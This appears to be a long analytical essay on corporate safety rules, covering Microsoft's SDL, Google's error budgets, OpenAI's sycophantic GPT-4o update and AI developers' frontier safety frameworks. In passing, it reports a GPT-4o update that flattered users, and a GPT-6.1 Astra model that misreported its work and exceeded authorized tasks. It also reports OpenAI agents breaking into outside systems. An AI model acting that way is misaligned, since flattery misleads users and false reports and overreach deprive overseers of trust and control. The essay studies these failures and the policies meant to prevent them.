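Uber's leaders had published values and left safety to the operations staff, whereas Microsoft began with an order from senior management. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, its chairman and chief software architect, emailed all full-time employees about what he called "Trustworthy Computing". He wrote that when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security". He also praised a change that stopped viruses spreading through the Outlook email program. The Register, which reprinted the email, replied that Microsoft had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation.

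There was reason to doubt Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance than the earlier ones, partly because it came from the most senior executive. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), published within days of the memo, advised judging Microsoft by its results.

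The first sign that Gates was serious about security was that Microsoft committed far more development time than it would have needed just to appear secure. According to a slide from USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, which cites a New York Times report of that week, 7,000 Microsoft programmers would stop development for all of February to train in security. That is more than 580 years of work for one programmer. By April, analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2002) thought the initiative might delay the next round of products.

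But a programmer cannot tell from a memo when a product is safe enough to release. Microsoft turned the priority into a procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and made it compulsory across the company in 2004. Under the SDL, teams consider how an attacker might exploit a design, use approved tools to write and test the code, and submit the product to a final security review before release. A security adviser can approve the product, approve it with exceptions that the team must correct in a later version, or withhold approval. A team that cannot agree with the adviser must meet the outstanding requirements or take the dispute to senior executives.

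The SDL therefore gave reviewers a recognised power to hold up a launch, which many of the practitioners in earlier studies lacked. It also left the hardest cases to executives, so the same written procedure can have different effects depending on whom they usually back. Teams have a reason to fix problems early if executives usually back the adviser, but an adviser who is usually overruled will learn to approve exceptions.

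When Microsoft extended the SDL beyond Windows, other product teams often criticised it as too centred on Windows, Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, recalled in a retrospective by Microsoft (2022). The company kept a single SDL but accepted that its requirements would vary by product and feature. That is a sensible response to the complaint that general guidance does not fit particular jobs, but each variation also gives teams something to negotiate over.

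In 2023 intruders linked to China obtained a Microsoft signing key, used it to forge credentials for email accounts, and read the mail of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, reported in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It concluded that the company had drifted away from Gates's memo. According to the board, Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused a major outage, and had not yet automated it, so an old key that the company should have retired still worked two years later.

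The following month, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had done 22 years earlier. Microsoft also announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on its security plans.

The rules may have worked while a leader insisted on them and weakened when attention moved elsewhere. The repeated instruction and the executives' role in settling disputes both fit this explanation, as do the findings on leadership commitment in Smith and colleagues' survey.

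However, the SDL lasted long after Gates gave up daily work at Microsoft in 2008, so it did not depend on him. The failure also arose in a different part of the business. One team can follow every step for writing secure code while another leaves an old key in use. In that case, part of the problem is a static document, written when the company sold software on discs and still applied now that it runs its customers' email.

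Outside pressure may also explain the leaders' insistence. Gates acted after years of complaints about viruses, and Nadella after a damning federal report. If the pressure comes from customers and governments, their continued attention matters more than a change of chief executive. Records of the final security review could separate these explanations. Leadership would be the likelier cause if advisers withheld approval less often, or executives overruled them more often, as the memory of 2002 faded. If those rates stayed constant, the likelier cause would be the gap in the rules.

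Linking pay to security is meant to keep Microsoft's leaders insisting on it after the initial enthusiasm fades, because those who neglect it lose money. How well this works depends on what the company measures. Progress against a plan is easier to measure than security itself, and Microsoft writes the plan. Executives could complete every milestone and still miss the next forgotten key, which would be another case of means–ends decoupling.

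### Google's error budgets

Google avoids much of this argument in its reliability rules because it can measure the failure it wants to limit. For an online service, engineers set a service-level objective, such as handling 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure over 30 days.

The method starts from the premise that some failures will happen. A speaker in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* credits Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded Google's reliability engineering team, with observing that 100% is the wrong target for almost everything. Each further improvement takes much more effort than the last and benefits users less.

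*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rule for an imaginary online game. It counts failed requests rather than minutes of downtime, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. Counting requests gives more weight to failures that affect more people. A complete outage would use up the 1,000 failures in about 40 minutes at average traffic, but in about 13 minutes at three times the average.

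Once failures exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except fixes for security flaws and the most urgent bugs, until the service is back within its target. Without these exceptions, a freeze could leave users exposed to the problem that caused it. Thurgood writes that the policy is not a punishment. Changes cause roughly 70% of the outages, so fewer releases should reduce failures.

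Other clauses govern what engineers work on during a release freeze. If their own code or a procedural error used up the budget, they must work on reliability. They may keep developing features if a company-wide network failure caused the problem, or if another team's service caused it and that team has frozen its own releases. Read literally, these clauses let engineers build new features during a freeze but not release them.

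The policy also covers faulty monitoring. The team may keep working on features if the monitoring counted errors that affected no users, but must work on reliability instead if it missed errors that should have used up the budget.

Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* argues that error budgets remove a built-in conflict between the engineers who keep a service running and the developers who want to change it. Without a budget, a reliability engineer who wants to delay a release has to persuade a developer with a deadline that the release is dangerous. An error budget lets them settle the question once, when they choose the reliability target and before anyone knows whose release will be delayed. It also gives developers their own reason to avoid failures, because failures use up the budget they need for their next launch.

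Even when a threshold is measured, people can dispute the calculation or what the team must do, and Thurgood refers those disputes to the chief technology officer. A firm may also be tempted to soften a release freeze because of the disruption it causes. Google (2018) gives the example of an outage that uses a whole month's error budget in a day. Under a rolling 30-day count, the team would have to stop releases for a month, and Google concedes that "in practice, this may not be acceptable". It says the team should at least release much less often and spend the time working on the causes.

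Google's published versions differ in strictness. In the best-practices guide, the freeze ends when the service has earned back some of its budget or when a new month begins. An outage on the 29th would therefore stop releases for a day or two, while the same outage on the 2nd might stop them for four weeks. Under the rolling count, the date would make no difference. In Google's worked scenarios, reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause. Routine errors already use half the service's budget in those scenarios, so about 21.6 minutes of complete outage would exhaust the rest.

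It is much less clear whether teams obey such policies. The public evidence consists mainly of guides, templates and practitioners' accounts. Google has also published a long report on service-level objectives, with case histories from the oilfield services company Schlumberger and the note-taking company Evernote, but a firm can adopt a target and still keep releasing when it misses it. Error budgets are well designed, but their rate of enforcement is unknown without a list of every occasion on which a service exceeded its budget and a count of the ordinary releases that went out before it recovered.

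### Why many harms have no such meter

Google's computers record a failed request within a fraction of a second, and engineers can usually agree that it failed. But a teenager groomed by an adult through a chat may tell nobody for years. The number of harm reports also depends on how easy it is to complain, so a firm that improves its reporting form may appear to become more dangerous.

An increase in a rare harm is hard to detect even when every victim reports it. If a service fails 1,000 requests in a million and that rate doubles, the next million requests will produce about 2,000 failures, an obvious increase. But if a product seriously harms one user in a million and that rate doubles, there is still a 41% chance of seeing no more than one case among the next million users, so the firm could easily believe that nothing had changed.

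An error budget also requires the firm to state how much failure it will accept. A firm that can openly accept 1,000 failed requests can hardly announce a tolerable number of assaults, although any widely used product carries some risk.

Firms can measure a precursor to harm, such as flagged messages in a trial or the seconds a driver spends looking away from the road. Uber's later camera system did this by detecting inattention before any crash. The difficulty is choosing the right precursor.

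### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had plenty of measurements, but they were misleading. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published a week later, explains what happened.

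The fault arose in training, where OpenAI rates a model's answers on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor answers that agree with the user. OpenAI believes the new score, combined with other changes that had each looked useful alone, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

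OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, such as someone who wants help with a weapon. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, including users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The Model Spec therefore worked as a safety principle that a model could violate without failing a launch test.

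The people who approved the update saw good results from OpenAI's standard tests, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style, so executives did not have a clear warning. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call".

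The users' approval was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and in the trial it also counted thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences between versions and patterns of use. If people enjoy flattery, that would distort both the training and the trial. Only the testers had the job of judging whether the model behaved as the company intended. Their evidence was more relevant, but they had no figures to compare with the trial's.

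OpenAI would have lost little by delaying the update, compared with the other cases. It had issued five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so users could have waited for a sixth. OpenAI also withdrew the update quickly. By Sunday 27 April it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company could not take back advice the model had already given.

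The account comes from OpenAI, and its most credible part is the admission that the company overrode testers' doubts, since it had little to gain by inventing them. OpenAI does not say how many testers had doubts or who decided to override them. Staff also emphasised different causes. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes one model designer who blamed unintended effects of the instructions that accompanied the model at launch, while the head of model behaviour said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback. More than one of these explanations may be right.

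OpenAI then changed the rule, saying its safety review would formally treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It promised to block launches on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (A/B tests compare two versions of a product). It also promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly for each launch and to add tests for sycophancy.

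The nearest public example of the new rule in use came in September 2026, when OpenAI abandoned the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in company tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond its authorized tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the company would investigate the cause and reuse the underlying model in later versions.

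Deception is one of the problems that OpenAI named in 2025, so the decision matches the new rule. But neither report links the two, and the company had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had broken into outside systems that summer, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI had also paused some work on an earlier Astra model in August, which Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) attributes to concerns about cyberattacks. OpenAI has since said that an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, can block even internal use of Astra and similar models.

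GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier case than GPT-4o, because it did badly on OpenAI's own tests and the results supported stopping it. OpenAI's 2025 promise was harder to keep, because it covered a model that scores well and pleases users but leaves a few experienced testers uneasy. Holding back such a model would be the clearest evidence that OpenAI had changed how it weighs those testers' judgement. It would also be hard for outsiders to see, since a company has little reason to announce that it delayed an update nobody was expecting.

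## What AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to

OpenAI's promise to listen to uneasy testers concerns how its products behave in everyday use. The company has separate rules for the most severe risks, which it publishes in a safety framework, and most of its main competitors do the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do and reviews developers' risk assessments.

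### From a risk to a decision

Frameworks differ in detail, but most follow the same sequence. The counts come from METR's comparison of the twelve.

1. The developer chooses the risks it will cover. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.
2. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do before severe harm became much more likely. Nine frameworks have such thresholds.
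3. It tests its models against the thresholds. Nine frameworks state when or how often, usually before deployment and sometimes during training or afterwards. Seven promise to draw out a model's full abilities, since a model without the right tools or instructions can look weaker than it is.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards. All twelve frameworks include limits on what users can do with a model, such as filters. Eleven include security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.
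5. If the safeguards are not good enough, the developer holds the model back. Nine frameworks give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.
6. Someone approves the decision. All twelve frameworks include some form of accountability, though it may be no more than an intention to set up oversight.

Halting deployment keeps a dangerous model away from customers, but someone could still steal it, and it could still do damage while employees test or use it. A developer worried about these risks also needs a rule that applies during training.

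### Cyber offence in three frameworks

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind treat the same danger, a model that can attack computer systems, in quite different ways.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI must have suitable security while developing such a model and adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

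OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a Critical model in cybersecurity can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the High threshold was vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also pointed out that High requires a model to automate part of the work. A model that made human hackers far more effective might therefore do a lot of harm without reaching the High threshold.

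On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on tests and expert assessments, it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited this preliminary evidence, along with its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI therefore acted before it was certain, which matters because the tests can take weeks and a model may be dangerous in the meantime.

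OpenAI can still release a model it has rated Critical. In November it gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which was built to find and exploit security flaws and had also been rated Critical. The company said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Those findings can help defenders repair Linux or attackers break into it, so the main safeguard is OpenAI's choice of customers.

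OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of each threat. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes safety reviews before a model moves to the next stage, overseen by the group and a board committee. OpenAI's policy also includes a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has its own risk tiers for cyber offence and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three areas in the first document.

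Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has no cyber threshold in its main table, meaning no level of hacking ability at which a particular safeguard is required. The table covers two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. METR had listed cyber operations among the risks covered by the 2025 version. Anthropic can still examine cyber risk in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months and which must explain how it chose the risks to assess. But its policy has no equivalent to OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, which a model with Astra's skills would cross.

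Anthropic lists its own plans for the risks in the table separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, its own plan includes filters, access controls and work to find ways around them. It recommends requiring every developer to make a strong argument that such misuse will not become significantly more likely, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but the approval procedure does not specify who prevails if they disagree.

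Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, includes cyber among its misuse risks. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes precautions. However, the recommended security for a model's weights can change if other public models have similar abilities and weaker protection, so the same cyber capability could call for different security depending on what competitors had released.

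### What the SaferAI scores measure

The most detailed assessment of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each firm on each criterion, it gives a score, the relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

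Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A firm that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, more than any of them scored individually, because different firms do best on different criteria.

| Area | What a framework should contain | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find known and unknown risks and work out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
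| Risk analysis and evaluation | The most risk the firm will accept, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they keep working | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries but may still need to invent methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI. An AI developer could, for example, copy much of how a bank sets up its internal audit. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice scores only 39%, so a developer that wanted to do better would have to go beyond anything its competitors have written.

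A score measures how much of this a firm has put in writing. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether the firm does it. The score also records whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. A developer would gain marks for promising an audit even if it never held one, and would get none for audits it never mentioned. The scoring also involves judgement, so small differences between firms mean little. Cohere's low score may partly reflect the focus of its framework. According to METR, the framework emphasises risks in particular fields, including child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, whereas the SaferAI study mainly looked for rules about catastrophes.

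The scores also cannot show whether frameworks reduce harm. The catastrophes they address are so rare that nobody can compare how often they happen at firms with strong and weak frameworks. A developer could score 100%, follow its framework fully and still have chosen safeguards that don't work, which Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field this young, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to write their rules.

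### Vague limits and unclear authority

All twelve firms scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest risk a firm is willing to accept, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. An explicit tolerance, using invented figures, might be a yearly chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that a model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. The study argues that without an explicit tolerance, outsiders have to guess from a firm's safeguards how much risk it accepts. It adds that a stated number lets everybody see if the firm later relaxes it.

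Nobody can calculate such a probability with much confidence. A firm might arrive at 1 in 100,000 by choosing convenient assumptions, and the number would look more scientific than it was. But a tester can check a tolerance that isn't expressed as a probability. Stelling and colleagues want firms to turn the tolerance into pairs of measurable conditions, so that when an indicator of danger reaches one level, an indicator of the safeguards' strength must reach another. For instance, a framework could require that if a model completes half of a set of simulated attacks, its filters must withstand 200 hours of expert attempts to get past them.

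Even a careful threshold leaves room for argument. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if a measure of AI scale had been growing ninefold a year, doubling the speed would mean 81-fold growth, because two years' growth would fit into one. These criteria are far more precise than "severe", but researchers still have to estimate what the pace would have been without AI's help.

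Many frameworks also use discretionary wording, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for important actions like pausing development. A firm that writes "we may consider pausing" instead of "we will pause" can comply by thinking about the matter and carrying on. On Kydland and Prescott's account, a firm would write this if it wanted goodwill now and freedom later. A firm might also write it because it doesn't know what its next model will do, and Stelling and colleagues accept that such flexibility may be practical. Several firms could easily reduce the doubt about their motives by stating what evidence they would consider, who would consider it and by when.

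Discretion can also make a firm more cautious than its written framework requires. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to meet higher safety and security standards. He said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). This is some evidence that a developer will slow down without being forced to, though Anthropic announced the standard and the delay together, so outsiders could not have predicted the delay from an earlier written threshold.

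The study found it unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% and was the only firm to describe a comparable post in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a related role. Seven of the twelve firms scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A risk officer can object before a launch, and an auditor can check afterwards whether the firm followed its own rules. A firm with neither may depend on the judgement of executives who also want the product released.

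Most firms also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of dangers. The rules for the invented teenage chat missed voice messages in much the same way. On the danger of people losing control of an AI system, firms usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would use, which leaves reviewers without a safeguard to check a launch against.

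The scores describe the documents as they stood in 2025. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July, so its 34% score applies to an older text. The new version introduced Risk Reports and includes a roughly annual outside check on whether the company followed its main procedures. It also turned some plans into public goals that the company says are not "hard commitments". A new assessment could therefore raise or lower the score. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

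### Measuring risk against competitors

Some frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six firms referred to risk in these relative terms, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

OpenAI's clause on competitors is the clearest. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

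The argument for such a clause is that a safeguard achieves little if anyone it stops can go elsewhere. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and those that paused would lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The strength of the argument depends on how many people switch. Suppose five firms offer equally capable models, and each receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month. One firm has no safeguards, so all of its requests succeed. The other four block 99% of theirs, then lower that to 50%, which is still more than the first firm blocks.

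| Refused users who switch to the unprotected model | Successful requests when four firms block 99% | Successful requests when four firms block 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,040 | 3,000 |
| Half | 3,020 | 4,000 |
| All | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Weakening the four firms' safeguards does no harm if everyone would otherwise switch to a riskier model, but it nearly triples the number of successful requests if nobody would. Williams and colleagues doubt that everyone would switch, because some people will not know about the riskier model or will find it harder to use. Others could use two models together and achieve more than with either alone. Switching hardly matters for harms that affect ordinary users, such as bad medical advice, because people who never meant to do anything dangerous do not look for the least safe model. These harms therefore grow with the number of people who use a less safe model.

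A developer would also have to know how strong its competitor's safeguards are. Firms keep some safeguards secret, and outside testing may not reveal them all. Judging a model's capability is no easier. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the threshold that required them. A firm under pressure to launch could easily overestimate how dangerous a competitor is.

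If every firm had such a clause, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them at once. Requiring each firm to stay above its competitor would not prevent this, because everyone could settle just above the weakest developer and then move down again when a weaker one appeared. Standards could also fall slowly, through decisions that each look harmless. If ten successive decisions each raised total risk by 5%, it would end up 63% higher. This resembles the gradual drift Vaughan described at NASA, except that each step would comply with the written rule.

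Meta's framework can produce a similar result through its definition of the "critical" threshold, which a model reaches only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two firms each release a model that would be enough to help a terrorist cause a catastrophe, neither model is essential, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the definition.

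European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best current practice, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. One clause in Anthropic's 2026 policy works a little like this. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. This is a stronger check than leaving the judgment to the executives who want to proceed.

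### Compared with ordinary product guidance

Each of the seven parts of ordinary product guidance has some counterpart in a safety framework, though often a weaker or narrower one. The table uses the invented chat as the example of product guidance.

| Part | Invented chat for teenagers | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety principle | "We protect young users." | Anthropic aims for its models' benefits to exceed their costs |
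| Review trigger | A new way for adults to contact minors | A stage of training, a planned deployment or a much more capable model |
| Risk threshold | More than 5 flagged messages in 10,000 | A dangerous ability that appears in tests |
| Red line | Never recommend a teenager to an unknown adult | Usually conditional, such as no deployment until safeguards are adequate |
| Baseline feature | Messages from unknown adults are off | Rare for everyday users; most safeguards apply only above a threshold |
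| Sign-off | The heads of product and safety | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic; often unclear elsewhere |
| Exception | A written waiver that lasts up to 30 days | OpenAI's competitor clause, which has no expiry date |

The main advantage of a safety framework is its public threshold, because tests can show that a model has crossed it before anyone is hurt. The comparison is weakest on the competitor clause, which can relax the central safeguard, whereas the chat's waiver never covers the red line.

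Safety frameworks also cover very little of what happens to most users. Meta's framework, published in February 2025, set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. Six months later, Reuters revealed that Meta's separate standards for chatbots allowed romantic conversations with children. Fully enforcing the safety framework would not have prevented such conversations. OpenAI's framework likewise had no category for flattery when the company released the GPT-4o update. Cohere and the chip maker NVIDIA are partial exceptions, because their frameworks cover illegal discrimination.

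Anthropic defends its narrow framework by saying it keeps attention on the worst risks, and it addresses the rest through a usage policy and other research. That is reasonable, since a document listing every possible harm could make the risk of biological weapons easy to miss among hundreds of routine checks. But a parent who reads only a developer's safety framework will learn almost nothing about whether the product is safe for a child.

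A published framework can still be hard to check, because much of the evidence on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold stays inside the company. By contrast, anyone with two test accounts can find out whether an app blocks messages from unknown adults, even if the firm's internal rule is secret. METR needed extensive private data to produce its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

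## How the written limits have been revised

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, large language models were essentially chat interfaces. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A policy that never changed would have been outdated within a couple of years. But the company that updates the policy is also the one it restricts, so it can loosen a limit just as that limit starts to affect what it can do. Comparing successive versions shows what a firm did when its own rule became inconvenient.

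### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's 2023 policy required a stricter set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL), at each capability threshold. According to Futurism, Anthropic pledged to stop training a model and refuse to deploy it if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the risks.

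Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in October 2024, retained the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but made the testing rules more flexible. Anthropic also disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced a test that the policy specified, omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one area, used tests that were not designed to establish the required safety margin. It said none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk.

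In three of these cases, Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the rule. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because frequent deadlines had led to rushed work. This reason is plausible, and outsiders would probably never have learned of a three-day delay if the company had not reported it. But a firm that relaxes each rule it breaks can eventually comply with all of them without changing its behavior.

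Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic added a threshold for weapons development but dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, rather than only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

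Anthropic gave a reason based on risk, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to get around its filters. But the timing suggests that the company may also have changed the standard because it could not meet it.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The strictest safeguards became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own until it has them in place.

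Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both limited to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The first is covered by the clause that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and must delay until its own precautions are at least as good. If a competitor has merely found a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

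Suppose three developers, including Anthropic, reach the threshold in the same month and one of the others has poor safeguards. Anthropic has no lead, and not every competitor can show that its model is safe, so neither duty applies. The old policy would have required Anthropic to stop if its own safeguards were inadequate, but under the new one it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The rule also treats uncertainty differently. Doubts about Anthropic's own safeguards used to count in favour of stopping. Both duties to delay now depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies, so Anthropic is free to continue when it is unsure about its competitors.

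### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

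Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it found a political climate hostile to regulation. It also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

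Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. Futurism quotes him telling TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, gives the most detailed explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. He writes that as Anthropic prepared for ASL-4, its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure those models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it by about as much.

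Declaring that a model had crossed the line could have done Anthropic great damage and, in his view, brought little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Anthropic's conduct at lower thresholds fits this account. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without knowing whether Claude Opus 4 required them. In February 2026 it decided that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. In both cases the precaution was not too burdensome for the company, whereas Karnofsky was worried about thresholds that would require a long pause.

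He also credits the old policy with real improvements. Many departments had to cooperate to make Anthropic's filters hard to get around, and he believes they would not have managed it without something very like the policy. In his experience, the policy worked mostly because everyone knew that leaders supported a public goal, and much less because of the threat of a halt. The new policy relies on the same effect. It publishes safety goals, and the main penalties for missing them are embarrassment and poor performance reviews. This is the judgement of one insider who championed the change, and he acknowledges that the new goals may not work as well.

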